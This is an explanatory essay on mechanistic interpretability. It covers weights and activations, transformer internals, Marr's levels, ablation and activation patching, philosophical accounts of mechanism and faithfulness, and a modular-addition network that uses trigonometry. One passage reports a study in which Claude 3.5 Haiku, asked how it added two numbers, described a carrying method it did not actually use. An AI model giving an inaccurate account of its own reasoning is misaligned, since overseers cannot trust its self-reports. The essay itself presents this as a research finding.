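# Mechanistic understanding of neural networks: what it means to know a network's parts and how they work together

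## What is inside a neural network, and why having the weights is not understanding

A neural network is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs other numbers. These networks translate text, recognise faces and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who train a network have every number in it on disk and can print out each step of its arithmetic for any input, but in most cases they still cannot explain how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works on this problem. Its researchers look for a network's mechanisms, meaning components and their activities, organised so that together they produce a behaviour, and try to describe them in terms a person can follow.

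### Weights, activations and neurons

Training sets a network's weights, also called parameters. These numbers stay the same from one input to the next and determine what the network computes. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a particular input, so they change when the input does.

The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum to get its activation. One common rule leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs.

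For example, a network might have two inputs and two neurons. Neuron A has weights 2 and −2, and neuron B has weights −0.5 and 0.5. The output is 0.5 times A's activation plus 2 times B's. If the inputs are 5 and 3, neuron A computes 2×5 − 2×3 = 4. Neuron B computes −0.5×5 + 0.5×3 = −1, which the rule turns into 0. The output is 0.5×4 + 2×0 = 2. If the inputs are 3 and 7, A's sum is −8, so its activation is 0. B's activation is 2, so the output is 4.

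That description includes all of the network's arithmetic, but it takes some thought to see that the network outputs the distance between the two numbers. Neuron A is active only when the first number is larger, neuron B is active only when the second is larger, and the output weights undo the neurons' different scales. This is a very small mechanistic explanation, and someone has to work it out from the six weights.

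That takes a minute with six weights, but a large language model has hundreds of billions, and its neurons are seldom as easy to interpret as A and B. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they activate in unpredictable patterns that do not match concepts people use. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons.

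### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a transformer predicts what comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of describing the parts of these networks that interpretability researchers still use.

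A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A table of weights, the embedding, then turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the start of the token's residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because layers only add to it, the residual stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

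Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's residual stream to another's. At the token "in", for example, a head might bring across something that earlier layers had added at "Tower". One group of the head's weights compares the stream at "in" with the stream at each token so far, and the result is a set of shares A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which add up to 1. Another group forms a matrix M, which fixes what kind of information moves. The head then adds to the stream at "in" the sum

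A₁·M·x₁ + A₂·M·x₂ + A₃·M·x₃ + …

where x₁ is the residual stream at the first token, x₂ at the second, and so on. If the share for "Tower" is 0.9, nearly all of what arrives comes from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two groups of weights do separate jobs: where the information comes from is one matter, and what the head carries over is another.

The other kind of layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It contains neurons like A and B above, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream, and it processes each token's stream separately.

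After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream at "in" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so if the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", the network gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome".

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only the embedding and the unembedding. Its weights are easy to read, because multiplying the two matrices gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. In a well-trained network, the table approximates how likely each token is to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Once layers are added between the two matrices, no such table exists, and the individual weights no longer have a meaning that anyone could look up. One could rotate the whole residual stream,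 adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and get exactly the same outputs from different weights.

### A program that never had source code

Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training rule, but they don't set its weights by hand. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on a stretch of text, checks the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. The procedure the network ends up carrying out comes from these adjustments, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

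In ordinary software, by contrast, a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, as Dario Amodei points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the work to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener controls the water and the light but not the exact shape.

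A compiled program is a closer comparison. Programmers write source code with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, discarding the names and comments. Someone who has only the compiled file can run it and read every instruction, and still not know what the program is for. Reverse engineers specialise in working that out. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's weights to the compiled file, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a person who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what the activations it connects represent.

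Olah argues that the number of weights doesn't rule out understanding a network, because compiled operating systems are also huge and people often manage to understand them eventually. But he concludes that nobody should expect a short answer, since the task must be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

The comparison with a compiled program breaks down at one important point. A compiled program once had source code, which gives reverse engineers something definite to recover. According to the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training a network goes straight from a goal to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. Olah's approach works only if the activations can be split into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. Programmers write such pieces into the source code that a compiler translates,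 but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces them.

### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists had met a similar problem long before. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, David Marr (1982) recalled the excitement when physiologists discovered single cells that responded to the sight of a hand, and the disappointment that followed. Finding a hand detector did not tell anyone how to build one. Marr thought that people who really knew how such a detector worked should be able to program one on a computer.

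Marr proposed that an information-processing device must be understood at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and the steps by which the device combines them, such as writing them in Arabic numerals and adding from the right with a carry. The implementation level covers how the algorithm is physically carried out, and the same algorithm can be carried out by a child with a pencil or by the wires and transistors in a till.

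In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that gets its last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The model matches the till at the computational level but not at the algorithmic level, and its own account did not reveal the difference. The researchers warned that even on short prompts their method caught only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it caught could be an artefact of their tools.

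Mechanistic understanding mainly seeks the algorithmic level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain why having the weights is not enough to reach it. Without some interpretation, we can only call the lists of activations the representations and the whole sequence of multiplications the algorithm. Those descriptions are true of every network, so they don't explain how a particular one works.

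*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) draws the lines differently. It counts the study of neurons and circuits (sets of connected components that carry out one task) as work on implementation, because it treats the units and weights as the counterpart of brain tissue. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because researchers measure the units and weights but hope to end up with a description of a procedure.

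The computational level can explain a lot about a network's behavior without any knowledge of its internal steps. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a network trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is itself likely text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. The prediction came from the training goal alone, so it leaves open what steps GPT-4 went through when it counted.

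### Ablation and activation patching

Since every activation is available, researchers can also change one while the network runs and see what happens to the output. Most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from these experiments, and two basic forms are common.

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. In the two-neuron network, setting neuron A to zero changes the output for the inputs 5 and 3 from 2 to 0 but leaves the output for 3 and 7 at 4, so the network needs A for the first pair but not the second. Zero is not always neutral, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average activation over many inputs.

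Activation patching means replacing an activation with the one the network computes on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The researcher runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer.

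Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that the Colosseum run scores 0 and the Eiffel Tower run scores 1. Suppose the difference is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 2 in the patched run. The patch then restores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%, of the original behaviour.

Patching is more selective than ablation. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect many things, such as that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation disturbs all of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. The result therefore concerns only the difference between the two prompts, so the Louvre experiment would not reveal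 a component that handles English in general.

### What, which inputs, and how

Three questions about a network are easily confused: what it does, which inputs mattered for a given output, and by what steps it works. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) make a related distinction between explaining why a system gave an output and explaining how it works inside. They reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

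A list of inputs and outputs shows what a network does only on the inputs listed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and people will never try more than a tiny fraction of them. Olah sees this as the main reason to read the weights. Like a program's code, a network's weights are a finite description that covers every input, for anyone who can understand them.

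Attribution methods score how much each part of one input contributed to one output. In image recognition they produce saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, and it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began on the website Distill in March 2020. Many researchers now use the term more loosely, for any work that looks inside a model.

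For the two-neuron network, all three answers are short. It outputs the distance between two numbers. If the inputs are 5 and 3, raising the 5 slightly raises the output by the same amount, and raising the 3 slightly lowers it by the same amount. The network subtracts each number from the other, sets the negative result to zero and passes on the other result. Another network could subtract the second number from the first, set the result to zero if it is negative, double it, and then subtract the original difference. For 5 and 3 that gives 4 − 2 = 2, and for 3 and 7 it gives 0 − (−4) = 4. This network gives the same output as the first for every pair of numbers and responds in the same way to a small change in either input, so only the answer about steps differs.

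## What counts as a mechanism

The two networks that compute distances differ in mechanism, a word philosophers of science have spent decades trying to define. These philosophers drew mostly on biology, where researchers also study complicated systems that nobody designed, and some interpretability researchers now use their definitions.

### Parts and what they do

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that explaining an event meant deriving it from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), argue that biologists seldom work this way and instead "explain why by explaining how". For example, a cell makes at most three molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, for each unit of oxygen it uses. Stating that regularity as a law would only repeat what biologists observed. The explanation is that the process that makes ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions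 that ends in water.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Many later writers start from this definition. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation matters too, since the signal fails if the cells are too far apart.

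Machamer and colleagues also hold that a complete description has no gaps. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, the biologist must be able to say which activity each arrow stands for. Suppose a researcher finds that an attention head moves information from "Tower" to "in", and that the network then predicts "Paris". This account has a gap because it leaves out how the information raises the logit for "Paris".

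Later philosophers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version on which many now agree: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. A mechanism need not work regularly or serve a purpose, but it is always the mechanism of something. Craver, Glennan and Povich write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that there is no mechanism of a worm, only of things the worm does, such as backing away from a touch. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 itself has no mechanism, though there may be one by which it counts letters.

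The encyclopedia lists correlations, jigsaw puzzles, the periodic table and mathematical proofs as things that are not mechanisms. The inclusion of proofs raises a doubt about neural networks, because on paper they are mathematical functions, and the fact that 0.5×4 + 2×0 equals 2 is not an event with a cause. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, answers that neurons are abstractions of components in physical hardware, so their activities are ultimately physical events. This answer seems sufficient, because a computer running a network computes some numbers before others, and changing an early one changes the later ones.

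### Finding the working parts

Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a strategy that Bechtel and Robert Richardson set out in 1993. Researchers break a system down in two ways. Functional decomposition splits the behaviour into simpler operations, as when biochemists divide the breakdown of sugar into separate reactions. Structural decomposition splits the object into parts, as when microscopists found folded membranes inside mitochondria. Localisation then links each operation to a part that performs it.

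Most ways of dividing a system into pieces don't help explain how it works. If a heart is diced into cubes, no cube does anything that helps explain how the heart pumps. Researchers look for working parts, which are parts that carry out one of the operations. Linking a part to an operation is also evidence that the part is real. From the nineteenth century until the 1960s, many biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure seen in stained cells, was an artefact. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was, after producing similar shapes from materials much like those in the stains. The doubts ended after Palade found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them into packets for export.

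Interpretability researchers run the same risk, because their techniques can identify parts that the network does not use. Neurons and layers are built into the architecture, but they aren't necessarily working parts. Rabiza's main example is a 2021 study in which Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers of an image classifier into families and traced the weights between them. Simple edge filters feed detectors for fragments of lines, which combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, and these combine into detectors for curves. The researchers then set out to write this algorithm into a new network by hand. Rabiza calls this step recomposition. It is demanding because the new network will not work if a part is missing.

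### Craver's test

A researcher who has found a candidate part still has to show that it belongs to the mechanism. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test for this called mutual manipulability. A part belongs if it lies inside the system, some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity.

Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate it with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. A researcher can remove a touch-sensing neuron and see whether the worm fails to retreat, stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm retreats without a touch, or touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires. All three experiments have counterparts in the two-neuron network that computes distances. Ablating neuron A corresponds to removing the worm's neuron. When the inputs are 3 and 3, both neurons are at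 zero, and forcing A up to 4, which corresponds to stimulating the worm's neuron, raises the output from 0 to 2. Changing the inputs to 5 and 3, which corresponds to touching the worm, raises A from 0 to 4.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the test is incoherent. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's retreat, and a part cannot be the cause or the effect of the whole that contains it. A clean experiment would have to change the retreat without directly changing any of its parts, which is impossible.

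Craver and colleagues reply that nobody intervenes on the whole. The experimenter intervenes on the start of the process, the touch, and measures both the neuron and the end of the process, the backward movement. On this view, a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the start and the end. They also require that the activity the experimenter forces on the part be of the same kind, and in the same range, as its natural activity. If a touch makes the neuron fire in bursts, then a retreat caused by a steady 80 pulses a second is poor evidence about how touch causes retreat. The same goes for networks. If the inputs run from 0 to 10, neuron A never exceeds 20, so forcing it to 1,000 reveals little about its role.

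Craver offered the original test as sufficient for including a part, but a part can belong to a mechanism without passing it. Only failure in both directions shows that a part is irrelevant. This matters for networks because removing a component changes nothing if another component does the same job.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, repeats that the conditions on interventions make the original test impossible to carry out. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call the criticism of that test decisive, but report that its successor is gaining acceptance in various fields. The outcome of this dispute matters little for interpretability, because ablation and patching already have the revised form, in which the researcher sets the input, changes a component and reads the output.

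### How it works and how it came to be

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. One can explain why a balloon expands by citing an earlier event, such as someone heating it, or by describing what happens inside, where the gas molecules speed up and hit the rubber harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind etiological and the second constitutive.

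For a neural network, most of the relevant history is training. McCoy and others' result on GPT-4's letter counting concerns that history, not the steps by which GPT-4 counts. Someone can also know every step of the distance network without knowing why training produced it rather than one that doubles and subtracts.

Some researchers want a general theory of that history. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. Weights move during training much as objects move through space, and the adjustments made in training act as forces. The theory deals mainly in overall quantities, such as how a network's performance changes with its size. Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics. Despite its name,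 learning mechanics is a theory of the forces that shape a network and does not describe the mechanism the network ends up with.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on this philosophy to define the field. The paper counts an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

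A model-level explanation is about the network itself, which for a language model means the function from a text to the probabilities of the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes at least a rule for picking a token from those probabilities, and often search tools or other models. Suppose a chatbot answers the same question differently on two occasions, and the explanation given is that it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. This may be correct, but it is not a model-level explanation, because the picking happens outside the network.

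Ontic explanations refer only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Similarly, an explanation of a network would fail if it relied on a "French neuron" when no neuron or combination of neurons does that job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a 2023 explanation by Vikrant Varma and others of why some networks start to generalise only late in training is not ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

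A causal-mechanistic explanation must give a continuous chain of causes from start to finish. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate faster, which pushes them further apart. The general law that metals expand when heated doesn't give this chain. Neither do correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, or statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood." Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten also falls short, even though it refers to real atoms. In a neural network, the observation that a neuron is active whenever the text is in French isn't a mechanistic explanation until someone shows what the neuron does to later layers.

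*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, clarifies the last clause by defining a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions. For example, "Neuron A handles the cases where the first number is larger" is falsifiable because it implies that removing A will not change the output for the inputs 3 and 7. No experiment could count against "The neurons cooperate in whatever way gives the right answer," so that explanation is not falsifiable.

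These four conditions do not guarantee a good explanation. A printout of every activation the network computes for one input appears to meet all four, because it concerns the network alone, refers to real activations, leaves no gap and makes exact predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such a trace, which they call the straightforward explanation, always exists, but they say it is usually a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want a description that is compressed and that people can understand. Compression alone is not enough, since zipping a document, for example, doesn't help anyone understand it.

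### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

An explanation can meet the four conditions and still be wrong about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two senses in which it can be faithful. They define both for a network M, an explanation E written as a runnable procedure, and a collection of inputs D.

- E is behaviourally faithful if E and M give the same outputs for the inputs in D.
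- E is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, for the inputs in D, the intermediate values that E gives for each layer closely match M's activations at that layer.

Suppose a researcher explains the two-neuron distance network by the steps of the other one, which doubles and subtracts. The outputs always match, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful. But for the inputs 3 and 7, its intermediate values are 0 and −4, while the network's neurons have the values 0 and 2. The explanation describes how the network could have worked. Philosophers of mechanism call this a how-possibly account, as opposed to a how-actually one.

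Both kinds of faithfulness depend on the choice of inputs. If the first number is always larger in D, then "subtract the second number from the first" is behaviourally faithful, even though it gives −4 for the inputs 3 and 7.

Applying the definition of explanatory faithfulness also requires a rule for translating an explanation's values into the network's. For example, "subtract each number from the other and set negative results to zero" is a good account of the two-neuron network, but for inputs 5 and 3 it gives 2 and 0, while the neurons' activations are 4 and 0. The values match only if we add that A's activation is twice the difference. The rule must be fairly strict, because a loose enough rule could make almost any explanation match almost any network.

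### Does a trained network contain an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and claim that a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs it never met in training, already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation, and they see the researcher's job as extracting it. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The world has regularities, and the training data inherit them.
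2. A network could not do well on new inputs, except by a miracle, unless it had captured some of these regularities.
3. What it has captured takes the form of internal steps that lead from the input to the output.
4. If a researcher's account predicts the activations at every layer, and experiments on those activations bear it out, it would be another miracle if the account were not roughly right about the steps.

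The talk of miracles comes from an argument in the philosophy of science that Hilary Putnam made famous. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be miraculous if the theory were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also infer that a network has only one ur-explanation, which is a more contentious claim.

A network that has only memorised its training data is a problem for the argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite 2017 work by Chiyuan Zhang and others on networks trained to reproduce randomly assigned image labels. Such labels have no regularities for a network to learn, so it cannot predict the labels of new images and has no predictive success to explain. But it still goes through internal steps, and ablation would still show which activations matter for which image. It has a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, although the shortest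 description of that mechanism may be about as long as the list of labels.

Networks that combine many rough rules are a harder case, because they do succeed on new inputs. A network might classify film reviews with hundreds of small rules: "superb" counts in favour, "not" shortly before it counts against, and a mention of the running time counts slightly against. Each rule is right more often than wrong, and together they are nearly always right. The network has picked up surface regularities that go along with the reviewer's opinion in this kind of text, but it has captured nothing like the opinion itself. Similarly, Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets for centuries without being true.

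A network must therefore capture regularities to succeed, but these may be shallow. In that case, researchers can still extract a long list of rules. A researcher who reports that the network "judges the reviewer's opinion" describes its behaviour almost correctly but is wrong about the steps that produce it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They note that some ur-explanations will not be interesting, because networks sometimes memorise answers or resort to "bags of faulty heuristics". They reply that researchers have found genuine algorithms in at least some cases, and cite Neel Nanda and others (2023), who worked out how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They also admit that some other published explanations fit less well layer by layer, and that replacing the real computation with those explanations noticeably changes the network's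 performance. The statistical tests in use may be much too weak to show explanatory faithfulness. This evidence supports the claim for particular behaviours of particular networks, but gives little reason to assume it for everything a large language model does.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's work suggests a different objection. They insist that a mechanism in nature does not itself explain anything, because an explanation is something a person produces in words, diagrams or equations. Cells, for example, made proteins long before anyone explained how. On this view, a network contains a mechanism but no explanation. The difference is partly one of wording, since explanatory faithfulness only requires the researcher's account to match the network's steps, whatever one calls them. But saying that a network contains an explanation suggests that the explanation is already in terms people can follow,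 and nothing in the argument establishes that.

### Whose concepts, and at what level

Every explanation depends on the person who gives it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss at length. Researchers start from their own concepts. For example, many use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Anyone who uses this method assumes that a few items at a time are enough and that adding them is the right way to combine them, so the items reflect these assumptions as well as the network. Aims matter too. An engineer who wants to adjust a model's tone needs less detail than an inspector who must guarantee that the model is safe.

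Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept both points and conclude that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter. But once a researcher has proposed an account and a rule for translating between it and the network, the interpreter makes no difference to whether the account is faithful, meaning whether its values match the network's activations. The interpreter's concepts and aims affect which accounts researchers propose and which of the faithful ones are worth having.

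Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", as though each network had one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the truly mechanistic one. An account of a reflex can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but the firing has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues propose judging a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different divisions to suit different purposes.

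The argument for many levels conflicts less than it seems to with the idea of a single ur-explanation, because accounts at several levels can all be faithful if the small mechanisms are parts of the large ones. But it reveals a limit in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, which compares values layer by layer. An account that treats ten layers as one step doesn't describe the nine sets of activations in between, and the definition doesn't settle whether that counts against the account. The argument also doesn't make every division acceptable, since cubes of heart tissue, for example, are still not working parts.

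Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Many algorithms can produce the same correct answers, but they tend to fail on different inputs, so well-chosen edge cases can reveal which one a network uses. And no one can say what a part contributes without seeing how changing it affects the network's behaviour.

Another objection is that Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition leaves out the systems people use. They write, "Though models may think, only systems behave". If an assistant runs searches, keeps notes and consults other models, an account of one network may explain little of what it does. Something inside the network may only point to a process elsewhere. They accept this limit and suggest that a separate field might explain whole systems. The philosophers' accounts give no reason for the exclusion, since a system built around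 a network also has parts and activities, and the network is one of the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field settled on single networks by historical accident.

### The word "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" causes confusion because it has several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who traced its history, found four. In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic if it explains a network through its causal mechanisms. In the broad technical use, it is mechanistic if it describes a network's internals at all. The other two uses are cultural. The narrow one covers work from a particular community, which grew up around the Circuits articles and has close ties to AI safety. The broad one covers interpretability research in general, especially on language models.

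These senses of "mechanistic" classify some studies differently. A study that only finds which activations correlate with the language of a text is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. A careful causal experiment by language-processing researchers with no connection to the Circuits community is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, but members of that community may not call it mechanistic. Williams and colleagues deliberately include such work, along with older research on explaining AI systems that had the same aim.

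Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition mainly fits the narrow technical use. Three of its clauses concern what makes an explanation a good candidate for describing a real mechanism, but they say the model-level clause reflects the habits of a community. They add that the label does not indicate quality, and that research outside it, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may be just as useful in practice.

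## Networks that give the same answers by different mechanisms

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation on any subject for an hour by looking up every reply. Programmers begin with all the conversations that people could type in an hour, a number that is enormous but finite because English has a finite number of words. They keep the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly and record them on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

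Block used the example to argue against the view that conversational intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types. The machine has that capacity, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

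Not everyone accepts this verdict. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought a robot that behaved exactly like a speaker would have as good a claim as a person to know the language, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

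People who study neural networks need only the point, which Dummett also grants, that two systems can behave alike and work differently, as the two distance networks do. They don't have to settle what counts as intelligent. Block's machine is an extreme case because, by one rough estimate he considers, its tape would have to hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. For a small enough task, though, a lookup table is practical, and researchers can compare it with a trained network.

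### Adding on a clock

A clock adds modulo 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock it shows 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. A table could store the answers to all 12,769 possible questions, but the network learned an algorithm that uses trigonometry, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as a genuine algorithm.

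The method also works on an ordinary clock. Give each number an angle, 30° per hour, so that 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. Represent each angle x by two values, cos x and sin x. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 7 and 8, the cosine and sine of the summed angle are 0 and 1, which give the direction 90°, the position of 3. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because 450° and 90° are the same direction.

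The last step gives every possible answer c a score. If a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle per step, here 30°, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The trouble is that the neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could tip the balance. A second circle helps. On this one each step is 150°, so the numbers go round five times before they return to the start. The number of turns is called the circle's frequency, so the two circles have frequencies 1 and 5. Numbers that are neighbours on one are far apart on the other, and adding the two scores separates them:

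| Possible answer to 7 + 8 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 and 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer, 3, scores 2, and the runners-up, 1 and 5, score 1. The lead has grown from 0.13 to 1.

Nanda and colleagues' network mainly uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding gives the cosine and sine of each number on these circles. The attention heads and neurons compute the products in the identities, and the weights from the neurons to the logits carry out the last step. The logit for c is approximately a weighted sum of five terms, cos(w(a + b − c)) with w = 2πk/113, one for each frequency k.

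### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues checked this account at several points inside the network. The embedding is a table of 113 rows that could contain waves of 56 different frequencies. Only six have a noticeable size, and later layers make significant use of five of them. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

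They then looked at the combinations of neuron activations that this matrix reads. According to the account, these should vary as cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and a single such term explains between 93% and 98% of the variation in each. The sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the output logits over all 12,769 questions. One frequency explains over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but less in the other 79.

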